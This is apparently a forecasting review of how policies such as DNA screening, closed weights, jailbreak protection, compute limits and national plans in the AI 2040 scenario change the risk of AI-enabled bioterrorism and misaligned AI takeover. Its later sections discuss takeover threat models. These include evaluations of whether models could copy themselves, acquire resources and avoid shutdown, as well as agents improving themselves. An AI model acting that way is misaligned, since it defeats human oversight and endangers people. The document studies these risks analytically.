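| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with all three safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

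With all three safeguards, the risk also returned to close to 0.3% in the scenario where AI had enabled 10% of non-experts. The superforecasters' answers about how AI would raise the risk were similar to the experts'. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament (XPT).

Seth Donoughe, one of the researchers, works at SecureBio, a non-profit that tries to prevent pandemics. He told TIME that AI could give many more people the expertise to cause a pandemic on purpose. Safety specialists had long thought that the difficulty of solving laboratory problems held terrorist groups back, and chatbots can now give amateurs accurate advice on them.

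The test score led to a higher forecast than the influenza scenario, which is odd because a good score only suggests that AI could help people in a laboratory, while the influenza scenario assumes that it has already helped them enormously. Experts may have thought that an AI able to match leading virologists by early 2026, the date given in the survey, would be far more capable by 2028. The gap could also be noise, since few people have practice distinguishing a 1.25% risk from a 1.5% one.

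### Two-thirds of the risk, or nine-tenths of the increase

The safeguards' 0.85-point reduction removes 68% of the total risk in the influenza scenario. As a share of the increase due to AI, it is larger:

(1.25 − 0.4) ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) = 89% of the increase

The 68% is smaller because it is a share of total risk, which includes epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. The 89% is the share of the increase in risk that the safeguards would reverse. The remaining risk would still be a third higher than the original 0.3%.

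The 89% is probably a little too high. It treats 0.3% as the risk without the new capability, but that was an unconditional forecast, so it allowed for some chance that AI would have the capability by 2028. Suppose an expert who gave the median answers put that chance at 10%. If x is the risk without the capability, then:

0.3% = 10% × 1.25% + 90% × x

This makes x about 0.19%. AI would then add about 1.06 points to the risk, and the safeguards would remove 80% of that increase.

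DNA screening might also stop attackers who had never used AI. If it lowered the risk from them from 0.3% to 0.2%, half of the remaining 0.4% risk would be due to AI, and the safeguards would have removed 79% of AI's contribution. Screening would then be more valuable to a government, because it would reduce the risk even if AI turned out to be little help to attackers.

Accidents could have the opposite effect. In a later survey by the Institute, "human-caused" explicitly included laboratory leaks. If the experts in this study counted leaks too, all three safeguards would do little to reduce that part of the risk, since a legitimate laboratory would pass a customer check and has little need for a jailbroken chatbot.

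Every epidemic covered by the question kills at least 100,000 people, so a 0.85-point reduction would save at least 850 lives a year on average. The figure could be far higher because the survey set no upper limit on deaths.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives an idea of how much higher. Its model covers attacks by individuals and very small groups. It starts with the number of people at different levels of training and estimates how many could make a virus, how many of those would get past existing defences, and how many would try. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic.

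Righetti considers a future in which AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and helps people plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the annual risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is also 0.85 points, which Righetti equates to an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. If the epidemics in the Institute's survey were about as deadly, the three safeguards would save a similar number of lives.

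In the model, protections on AI models would reduce the number of people able to make a virus, while DNA screening would increase the share of them who were stopped. Righetti assumes that existing defences would stop about a third of the people who could make a virus but lack a doctorate in laboratory biology. A policy that doubled that share to about two thirds would halve the number who got through, and so the risk from that group.

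Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower median estimates, in which the annual risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. The agreement between these figures and the Institute's is weaker evidence than it would be if the studies were independent, because Righetti worked on both and the Institute helped run the survey of reviewers.

### How much the answers vary

Forecasters disagree widely about risks this small, which medians don't show. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports answers to a nearly identical question about 2028 from a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. The question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, so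 the middle half of the answers spanned a factor of 200.

Two people with those starting points could both think that AI would roughly quadruple the risk and that the safeguards would then remove 68% of it. The person with the lower starting point would expect the safeguards to reduce the annual risk by about 0.014 percentage points, while the other would expect a reduction of about 2.8 points.

Individual forecasters are also very unsure of their own figures. Righetti gives a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% around the 1.0% estimate. The lower end equals the central estimate for a world without the new AI capabilities.

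### Which safeguard would do the work?

The 0.4% forecast applies to all the safeguards together, and experts could arrive at it with very different beliefs about each one. In the invented examples below, four experts agree that the risk is 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with all of them. "AI measures" means closed weights and jailbreak protection.

| Expert's view | AI measures only | DNA screening only | Both |
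|---|---|---|---|
| Screening does most of the work | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| AI measures do most of the work | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| The two are equally useful | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.4% |
| Either one is nearly enough | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.4% |

If a government could pass only one law, the first expert would advise it to require screening, and the second would advise it to regulate AI models. If a government already required screening, the fourth expert would tell it that also regulating the models would reduce the risk by only 0.05 points.

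The effect of closed weights is even harder to estimate, because the Forecasting Research Institute counted closed weights and jailbreak protection as one measure and has no separate forecast for closed weights. Its headline result mentions "anti-jailbreaking measures" and screening but not closed weights, so someone who read only that sentence could conclude that the 0.4% forecast would hold even if frontier models' weights were freely published.

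Combining the two makes sense because each does little without the other. People who can't jailbreak a company's chatbot could download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards, and if no such model were available, they could still get dangerous answers from a chatbot that lacked jailbreak protection. But a legislator considering a ban on open weights needs to know what it would add to the protections companies already have, and that can't be worked out from the combined estimate.

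The influenza scenario also made it hard to judge protections on AI models, because participants had to assume that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. Participants who took this literally might expect jailbreak protection to achieve little, since so many people already had the ability, while those who took it to mean that unrestricted models could provide such help would expect jailbreak protection to matter much more. DNA screening doesn't have this problem, since a person who knows how to make a virus may still need to buy materials.

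Researchers could separate the effects of closed weights, jailbreak protection and screening by asking about every combination of the three. That would take eight forecasts for each level of AI capability, or 16 for the two levels in the study. Sixteen is a lot to ask of people who have already considered 13 other scenarios, but researchers could randomly assign half the panel to each level, so that each person makes only eight.

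Forecasters may also have treated the safeguards' adoption as evidence about other conditions in the world. For example, they may have assumed that if major economies all required DNA screening, they would also be cooperating on other biological risks.

### A capability that arrived five years early

The median respondent expected AI to match the top team on the virology test only after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so. *Emerging technologies transforming the future of global biosecurity*, a review article, reports that o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both outperformed 94% of virologists with PhDs on the test.

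Another capability in the survey probably arrived early. Most experts expected these capabilities to appear between 2030 and 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute thought it likely that AI had already reached the required standard on long written questions about biological threats.

TIME combined the two findings in its headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said that the risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI passed the test, and now it had. But someone who had expected this to take until the 2030s might conclude that AI was advancing faster than they had thought and that the danger was closer. They might instead conclude that the test was easier than it looked, so passing it was weaker evidence of what AI could do in a real laboratory.

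The later panel somewhat supports the second response. Parry and colleagues began that project in August 2025, four months after the o3 result, and their panel's median estimate was still 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% among those who replied again after learning that chatbots had not significantly helped novices in a laboratory trial. But these were different people answering a slightly different question, so their answers don't show what the original experts would have said. The Institute planned to survey the original group again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they had predicted.

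The experts' error about timing is not evidence that they were wrong about the safeguards. Screening might remove the same share of the risk whether the capability arrived in 2025 or 2032. But a government that relied on the experts' dates would have expected to have at least five years to introduce screening.

### Screening rules since the survey

When the Institute published its study in July 2025, suppliers of synthetic DNA had no legal duty to screen their orders, according to TIME. But executive orders from both President Biden and President Trump had made federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also included screening.

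These conditions apply only to customers who receive federal money. Harvard's Belfer Center concludes that US frameworks have improved screening for federally funded research but don't bind all private suppliers. In the Institute's scenario, by contrast, major economies required all suppliers to screen orders and customers.

The number of suppliers the law covers matters because a few that don't screen could undo much of the benefit. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the American think tank IFP, estimates that the risk would fall meaningfully only if roughly 80% of commercial suppliers screened. If that is right, screening by the first half of the industry would make little difference by itself, and persuading the last few large suppliers might matter most.

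Suppliers that do screen seem to be good at recognising dangerous orders. The US standards agency NIST began monthly tests in August 2025. Each uses 1,000 genetic sequences, including 200 that a supplier should flag and 200 that it should let through. By July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75% of the sequences it should have flagged, above the pass mark of 95%. But the results cover only suppliers that took the test, and they don't measure how well suppliers check their customers.

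Screening also seems fairly cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from AEI, another American think tank, says the software generally costs little, while paying skilled staff to review doubtful orders costs more. It argues for making screening mandatory and notes that many companies already do it voluntarily.

How to interpret the forecast fall from 1.25% to 0.4% depends on whether experts accounted for this voluntary screening. If an expert did, the 1.25% would already include its benefits, and the fall would show what a legal requirement adds. If an expert assumed no screening, the fall would also include the benefits of screening that many suppliers were already doing.

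Support for a legal requirement has continued to grow. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) describes a 3 June 2026 appeal for mandatory screening and record-keeping, whose signatories included life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials.

### Open-weight models since the survey

Conditions now differ more from the study's assumptions about AI models than from those about DNA. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (July 2026) says that open models are improving rapidly and that anyone can adapt them in private, beyond the reach of any regulator. Companies can protect their closed models against jailbreaks, but the Belfer Center found that company safeguards followed no common standard and were vulnerable to competitive pressure. It also found that the United States had no comprehensive federal system for securing model weights or reviewing models before release.

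How much restricting frontier weights would help depends on which capabilities are dangerous. Axios points out that frontier models are much more likely than open ones to have the computing power to create something new. If the main danger is a new kind of pathogen, keeping frontier weights closed could prevent much of the harm. But the virology test that worried the experts measured how well models help with laboratory problems, and a model passed it in April 2025, so open models don't need to match the newest closed ones to give that kind of help.

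If open models trail the frontier by a year, a law that kept only frontier models closed would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a year. That could be enough time to introduce DNA screening, but it would not keep the risk at 0.4% if the forecast assumed that no open model would ever have the capability. A law that also covered less advanced models would delay the spread for longer, but it would affect many more developers and users. Neither law could recall weights that people had already downloaded.

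## What have forecasting exercises found about particular AI policies?

Forecasters have rarely estimated how much licensing, mandatory testing or compute reporting would each change the risk of an AI catastrophe. Two projects from 2023 came fairly close. In one, participants expected a restriction on language models to cut the chance of AI systems improving themselves from 90% to 67%. In the other, experts worried about AI put the risk of existential catastrophe at 18% if the United States adopted five policies from a list of twelve, and at about 28% if it didn't. But the first result is about self-improvement, which may not lead to catastrophe, and the second partly reflects other ways in which a world that adopts the policies would differ from one that doesn't.

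### Stopping AI from improving itself

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held AI Pathways, a two-day workshop built around four scenarios for 2030, which ranged from a lasting pause to human extinction. Aldred (2023) reports the median answers in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* and cautions that they are not fully authoritative.

Programs such as Auto-GPT, which had just appeared, wrap a language model in software that lets it work towards a goal over many steps. Participants worried that such an agent might improve its own wrapper, then use the better version to improve it again. One possible remedy was to restrict APIs, the interfaces through which software sends requests to a model, so that a model could not call itself. Another was an export control that would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a language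 model above a certain level.

| Policies in force | Chance of self-improvement |
|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 90% |
| API restrictions | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls | 60% |

Export controls seem to add only 7 percentage points, but they may matter much more than that. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance of adoption by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance. So in five of every seven futures with API restrictions, export controls would be in force too. If the chance of self-improvement is 60% in those five, it must be about 85% in the other two for the average to come out at 67%:

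5/7 × 60% + 2/7 × 85% ≈ 67%

On that reading, API restrictions alone would achieve little, which is plausible because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a company's API. But participants may have been thinking only of API restrictions when they answered the 67% question. Five or six people answered each question, so the medians aren't enough to tell which they meant.

### From self-improvement to catastrophe

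Turning these figures into an effect on catastrophe requires two more probabilities: the risk if AI systems improve themselves in this way, and the risk if they don't. If API restrictions affect the risk only by preventing self-improvement, then:

reduction in risk = (90% − 67%) × [P(catastrophe | self-improvement) − P(catastrophe | no self-improvement)]

Someone who puts those two risks at 10% and 2% should expect the restrictions to lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points. Someone who puts them at 10% and 9%, perhaps because they think AI would become dangerous anyway, should expect a reduction of only 0.2 points.

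The workshop did not publish either probability, but another of its forecasts gives a rough upper limit on the effect by 2030. The median participant put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by then at 2%. Even on the most favourable assumption, that every such catastrophe would involve self-improvement, reducing the chance of self-improvement from 90% to 67% would remove about a quarter of that risk, taking it from 2% to 1.5%. The effect by 2100 could be much larger.

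### Compute limits and the number of leading developers

For policies on computing hardware, the workshop used a different intermediate outcome, the number of frontier developers. Participants expected limits on training compute to increase that number, because the richest companies could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. Aldred gives the chance of more than ten leading actors in 2030 as "51% vs 68%" without saying which figure is which. Given that expectation, 68% must be the chance with limits and 51% without them.

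More frontier developers could intensify racing and raise the risk. The group that discussed compute limits thought this would probably matter less than the slower growth in AI capabilities. The forecasters therefore thought compute limits would help on balance, despite the rise from 51% to 68%.

The 51% is also hard to reconcile with the workshop's estimates of how many actors would be at the forefront of transformative AI, meaning AI at least as consequential as the industrial revolution. The median was four and the upper quartile was seven. The two questions may have concerned different dates or defined the forefront differently. If not, participants' estimates of the number of developers differed by far more than any effect they expected from compute limits.

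### Forecasts of which laws would pass

Participants gave a 15% chance that by 2026 the United States would require companies to report large training runs. President Biden's executive order introduced this requirement in October 2023, five months after Aldred published the forecasts, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The event therefore happened if the question was whether the government would introduce such a rule by 2026, but not if the rule had to be in force in 2026.

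Even on the first interpretation, one surprise is weak evidence about the forecasters' judgement, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven. The episode is more useful as a lesson in how to word questions about policy effects. A reporting rule that lasts 15 months and one that lasts until 2050 would both count as adopted, but they could have very different effects on the risk of catastrophe.

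More broadly, the participants predicted that the United States was unlikely to act before 2027 in a way that would reduce existential risk by more than a trivial amount. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the federal government was still looking for an approach in June 2026, though states had moved faster. The institute describes a frontier developer's proposal to write recent and pending laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law, and then to stop states from making their own rules. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to report every large training run.

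Workshop participants expected an AI catastrophe to make regulation more likely. They put the chance of US limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a "moderate" catastrophe happened first, and at 10% if not. To count as moderate, a disaster only had to lead a senior official from one of the UN Security Council's five permanent members to express concern publicly. Participants thought such a disaster was 80% likely by 2030. The United States did not introduce compute limits by 2025.

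Technology sometimes moved faster than participants expected. They gave open-source developers a 45% chance of matching GPT-4 by 2027, and Meta's openly released Llama 3.1 did so in July 2024. An export control on models at that level would now come too late to stop their spread.

### What concerned and sceptical forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's project in April and May 2023 asked directly about catastrophe. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the project recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned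 participant spent 31.

The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left either fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.1%.

Participants and researchers suggested about 250 developments that might change these estimates. They turned the best suggestions into forecasting questions, and participants answered most of these in about ten minutes each. Five of the questions were about policies. The table gives each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't.

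| Event by 2030 | Concerned: if it happens | Concerned: if not | Sceptics: if it happens | Sceptics: if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government implements at least five of twelve policy ideas | 18% | 27.8% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| At least four of the same twelve are being implemented | 20% | 22.9% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 21% | 21% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
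| Enforced international agreements pause AI development for six months | 9% | 21.8% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| An international body that includes the US and China promotes and checks AI safety standards | 17% | 22.2% | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Participants estimated only the risk if the event happened. The researchers calculated the risk if it didn't happen from that estimate, each person's overall risk estimate, and the chance they gave the event.

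The concerned group's figures for the first policy question differ by almost 10 percentage points, but that difference isn't an estimate of the policies' effects. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated each event as evidence about what the world would be like in 2030, so they decline to say whether participants thought the policies themselves would help. For instance, a six-month pause might suggest that the United States and China had learned to cooperate on many other issues.

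The first two rows also show how much the answers depended on how researchers asked. Participants spent about an hour on the question about five policies and ten minutes on the one about four. The gap between the concerned group's two medians was 9.8 points for five policies and 2.9 for four, a much larger difference than one extra policy seems likely to explain. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of adoption was 15% for at least four policies and 50% for at least five, even though a government that implements five has also implemented four.

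Every concerned participant who forecast the four-policy question would have been less worried if the policies were in force, though the median change was small. Many sceptics said that particular events would make no difference to their estimates, and a sceptic who starts at 0.1% can lower that estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Why required testing made no difference

The median concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at 21% whether or not the US government required testing. This is surprising, given the 98% support for testing in Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues' survey, which took place in the same two months of 2023.

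These answers don't necessarily conflict, since an expert can support a cheap measure without expecting much from it. The question was also vague. It didn't specify which dangers "AI systems" would be tested for, and it didn't include a requirement to stop the release of a system that failed, so a law requiring only basic product checks might have counted. Participants had ten minutes and the researchers did not collect detailed reasons, so nobody can tell which explanation is right.

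The concerned group gave a median 80% chance that the United States would require testing, compared with 10% among the sceptics. Someone who is almost sure a law will pass has already included it in their overall estimate of the risk, so its passage should change that estimate very little. But their estimate of the risk without the law could be much higher. If a law that is 80% likely to pass would halve the risk, a person whose overall estimate is 21% should put the risk at 17.5% with the law and 35% without it. Expecting the law therefore can't by itself explain why the two figures were identical.

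### How far policy news would move the estimates

Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered their estimates of the risk during the project, and three of those six cited the response of governments and the public to AI. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because they had come to think a slowdown in AI research was more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after deciding that the European Union and United States would probably adopt some regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that concerned participants often expected their estimates to change little if particular policies passed, which seems inconsistent with these changes.

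The researchers scored each question by how much a participant could expect to learn from the answer, as a share of what they would learn from knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. For the median concerned participant, the question about five policies scored 0.44%, the one about the pause 0.27%, and the one about required testing 0%. The highest-scoring question that would be settled by 2030, at 2.43%, asked whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would say they had halved their estimates of the risk.

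A policy that would have a large effect can still get a low score, because the score also depends on how likely the policy is. The concerned group's risk estimates were much lower in a world with a six-month pause, but the group gave the pause only a 5% chance. They would most likely learn that no pause had happened, which they already expected. The score also doesn't show whether a policy raises or lowers the risk, so a policy that doubled the risk could score as high as one that halved it.

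The project's main aim was to find questions whose answers would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of that narrowing would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if evaluators found no such abilities.

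Policy news would do even less to bring the groups together. Learning whether the government had adopted five of the twelve ideas would reduce disagreement by 0.05% for the median pair, while learning about the pause would increase it by 1.5%. Learning the answer to the question about four policies would increase it by 7%. The concerned group thought those policies were 65% likely, and the sceptics thought they were 15% likely. If Congress and the White House did not adopt them, as the sceptics expected, the concerned group would probably raise their estimates of the risk, while the sceptics' estimates would barely change.

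### Policies in the conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues drew the 75 questions in their conditional-trees study from 24 interviews. They then ran a longer survey of 13 questions, most of which they chose based on quick first forecasts. None of the 13 was simply about whether a government would adopt a safety law.

The researchers later compared their questions with popular ones from forecasting websites, including one about restrictions on compute. Superforecasters expected to learn 0.13% as much from the answer to the compute question as from finding out whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and experts would then conclude that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger.

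Government action matters in that question, but only in combination with a disaster. On average, the superforecasters thought that extinction would be 23 times as likely if both happened, although one person's very strong view had a large effect on the question's score. The concerned experts thought the risk would be about four times as high if heavy investment in AI, great difficulty in making it safe and too little political attention all occurred together. Neither result shows how much a better government response would help, because forecasters did not separately consider the same disaster, or the same technical difficulty, with a good response.

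The two projects are not independent, because all eight superforecasters in the conditional-trees study had also taken part in the adversarial collaboration. The superforecasters' low opinion of policy questions in both projects partly reflects the same people giving similar answers twice.

### Licensing and compute reporting

Licensing featured in both of the 2023 exercises, but neither produced a separate estimate for it. The AI Pathways workshop considered licences for large data centres, but Aldred's report gives no forecast of their effect. In the adversarial collaboration, licensing was one of twelve ideas from Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, proposed licences for large computing clusters and for developing frontier models, along with export controls, security features on chips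 and ways to shut down large clusters quickly. The forecast of 18% covers any five of the twelve ideas, including combinations without licensing.

Workshop participants forecast the chance that compute reporting would be adopted and expected it to have little effect on the number of frontier developers. The workshop published no estimate of compute reporting's effect on the risk of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of biological safeguards and its 2026 panel survey covered other measures.

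Reporting is especially hard to judge because a report does not make a model any safer. Someone has to notice the danger, decide to act and then succeed in preventing the harm. Suppose an expert thinks that reports would alert a regulator to half of the training runs that would otherwise lead to catastrophe, that the regulator would act on 30% of those warnings, and that its action would work 40% of the time. Reporting would then remove 6% of the risk:

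50% × 30% × 40% = 6%

A licensing law might make the regulator more likely to act, because a developer would need permission before starting. If the regulator refused or changed 80% of the runs it had been warned about, the same calculation would give 16%. A survey that asked for each of these probabilities would show whether experts who favour licensing over reporting expect regulators to learn more from it, or only to be more willing to act.

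## How much does risk fall under different national plans?

Some researchers estimate the risk of catastrophe under a whole national strategy instead of a single law. The AI forecaster Eli Lifland estimates a 75% chance that misaligned AI takes over if American companies race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at everything. His estimate falls to 55% if the United States only regulates its own companies, and to 28% if the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. The agreement accounts for only part of the gap between 75% and 28%, because governments that signed one would probably be more worried about AI than governments that raced, and more careful in other ways.

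### The plans in *AI 2040*

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, published *AI 2040*, a scenario by six authors that the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030, and the US president has to decide in 2029 how to respond. Lifland's supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, estimates what would happen if the United States attempted each of several plans from early 2029. The figures below come from *What Is AI 2040?* by Hamamoto (2026), who checked them against the supplement in October 2026.

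| Plan | What it involves | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | An international deal to slow down, with inspections and almost all AI research made public | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | The US sabotages China's AI projects and spends the longer lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
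| C+: domestic regulation | US regulation slows development by at least two months | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: lab spends its lead | The leading lab slows down by at least a month, without regulation | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | Labs go at nearly full speed and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

"Takeoff" here is the time between AI that can do all of a lab's coding and AI that could take over. The last column gives the range across five of the six authors, and the other figures are Lifland's medians. He left Plan S, an indefinite halt, out of this table, although the authors think it might be better than Plan A.

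Under Plan A, the two countries first declare their large purchases of AI chips and send inspectors to each other's data centres. They pause the training of new models while engineers install devices that can detect such training. Research resumes in 2030, in public, and stops again in 2035 when AI matches top human experts. Scientists spend the next five years learning how to make AI trustworthy before anyone builds superintelligence. There is no global regulator, so each country polices its own companies while the others watch.

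The plan assumes that neither side trusts the other. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but is not one of its six authors, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that a country secretly training AI on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing it.

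In the stories for Plans B and C, the United States also tries to negotiate, but it refuses to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, and the talks fail. Under Plan C, the leading lab then pauses reluctantly until its competitors catch up.

### What Lifland's figures imply

The risk of takeover under each plan is 100% minus the chance of avoiding takeover. Comparing the risks under two plans shows the effect of moving from one to the other.

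| Change of plan | Risk of misaligned takeover | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race to lab spending its lead | 75% to 60% | 15 | 20% |
| Race to domestic regulation | 75% to 55% | 20 | 27% |
| Race to sabotage | 75% to 50% | 25 | 33% |
| Race to verified slowdown | 75% to 28% | 47 | 63% |
| Lab spending its lead to domestic regulation | 60% to 55% | 5 | 8% |
| Domestic regulation to verified slowdown | 55% to 28% | 27 | 49% |

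Domestic regulation is the plan closest to the measures governments have debated most, such as licensing and mandatory testing. The estimated reduction in risk is 20 points if companies would otherwise race, but 5 if the leading lab would have slowed down anyway. The estimate covers any set of domestic rules that slows development by at least two months, so it can't show whether licences would reduce risk more than audits.

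Even the 5 points may be too low, because domestic regulation could lead to an international deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first. He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already accepted costs at home. Suppose, for illustration, that domestic regulation had a 20% chance of leading to a verified slowdown. The risk would then be:

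20% × 28% + 80% × 55% = 49.6%

That is about 10 points below the lab-led plan, twice the effect in the table.

Since July, the group has proposed several domestic rules. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers. Another would let them automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group admits these ideas are less polished than the scenario.

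Extra time alone can't explain the differences in risk between plans. If the leading lab uses its lead to slow down, takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer than in a race, yet Lifland puts the risk of takeover 15 percentage points lower. Domestic regulation lengthens takeoff by nearly five more months but lowers the risk by only 5 more points. He presumably expects a lab that chooses to slow down to use the time better, so the reduction in risk depends on the lab as much as on the plan.

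The future could also turn out badly without a takeover. If a misaligned takeover rules out a great future, Lifland's figures imply a 30% chance under Plan A, and a 15% chance in a race, of a future with no takeover that is still not great. The authors also worry about a world war, and about a president or chief executive using AI to become a dictator. These dangers may explain why Lifland gives sabotage and domestic regulation the same 25% chance of a great future, even though he thinks sabotage is slightly better at preventing takeover.

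### How far the authors disagree

Lifland writes that he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The other authors' estimates support that ranking but differ widely on the size of the benefit.

The authors disagree most about how dangerous a race would be. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover in a race, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives 55%. All the authors' estimates for Plan A fall between 70% and 81%. Moving from a race to Plan A would lower the risk by 60 to 71 percentage points in Kokotajlo's view and by 15 to 26 in Greenblatt's. Both recommend Plan A, but Kokotajlo expects it to lower the risk by at least twice as much as Greenblatt does, almost entirely because he thinks the risk in a race is higher.

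In an interview, Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%, without giving a baseline. Using his 90% risk of takeover in a race as the baseline would imply a fall of 75 percentage points, but the two figures may not describe the same thing. The 15% is lower than any author's estimate of takeover risk under Plan A in the supplement, perhaps because Kokotajlo was picturing a deal already in place, whereas Lifland's comparison covers attempts that go wrong.

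A plan's details can matter more than the choice between similar plans. The authors also estimated the chance of takeover in their particular story about Plan C. Kokotajlo and lead author Thomas Larsen said roughly 70%, Lifland and Romeo Dean about 50%, Brendan Halstead about a third, and Greenblatt about 20%. Lifland's estimate for Plan C in general is 60%, about 10 points higher than his estimate for the story. That gap is twice the difference he estimates between domestic regulation and a lab-led slowdown.

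All five authors who estimated each plan's chances think a race is the most likely. Larsen gives it 50%, and Lifland gives the lowest estimate, 25%. Their estimates for Plan A range from 3% to 15%, although a summary of the interview with 80,000 Hours gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". When two plans differ widely in risk, even a small shift in probability from one to the other can be worthwhile. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from a race to a verified slowdown would lower the overall risk by 0.47 points. Achieving the same reduction by moving probability from lab-led slowdowns to domestic regulation would take a shift of more than nine points.

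People outside the group disagree more fundamentally. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds the scenario implausible because he doubts superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. On that view, takeover is unlikely under any plan and a slowdown would prevent little. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the danger is greater than the group does. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to halt AI development altogether.

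### Greenblatt's earlier estimates

Greenblatt's earlier estimates of takeover risk, 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, refer to his own lettered plans, which he published in October 2025, nine months before *AI 2040*. In both sources, the letters run from the most cooperation to the least effort, but they stand for different plans.

| Letter | Greenblatt, October 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
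|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work | A verified slowdown stretches takeoff to about six years |
| B | The US government secures one to three years for safety work | The US sabotages China's projects, and takeoff lasts two to three years |
| C | The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months | The leading company slows down by at least a month |
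| D | A small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power | Companies race and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | Companies race and spend less than 1% on safety |

The 75% in both sources is a coincidence, because the two figures describe different scenarios. Lifland's is for a race in which companies make some effort on safety, and Greenblatt's is for a world with almost no such effort. Greenblatt puts the risk at 45% for the race in *AI 2040*.

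Greenblatt's estimates for the two Plan As also differ. In 2025 he put the risk of takeover at 7%, but every author's estimate for Plan A in *AI 2040* is at least 19%. He may have become more pessimistic. He may also have been judging a different thing, since the 2025 plan assumed strong cooperation and ten years for safety work, while the later estimates cover attempts at a slowdown that could end early or go badly. If so, much of the 12-point gap comes from the risk that governments carry out the plan poorly.

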